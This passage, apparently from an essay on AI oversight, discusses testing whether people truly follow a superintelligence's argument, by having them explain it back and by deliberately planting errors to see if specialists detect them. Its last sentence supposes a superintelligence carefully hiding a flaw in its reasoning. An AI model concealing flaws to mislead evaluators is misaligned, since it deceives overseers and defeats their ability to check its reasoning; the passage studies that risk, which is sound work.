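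Asking people to explain an argument back, or to apply it to a new case, would therefore tell us more than asking whether they followed it. Researchers could also plant mistakes. Leike describes a method in which researchers deliberately make an AI system's answer better or worse and measure how well people can tell the versions apart. In a superintelligence's case for evacuating the city, they could swap two causes or remove an assumption that the conclusion needs. If specialists cannot tell the damaged argument from the original, they have not followed it, however clear it seemed. If they can, they have followed at least the parts that the researchers damaged, though they might still miss a flaw that a superintelligence had carefully hidden.
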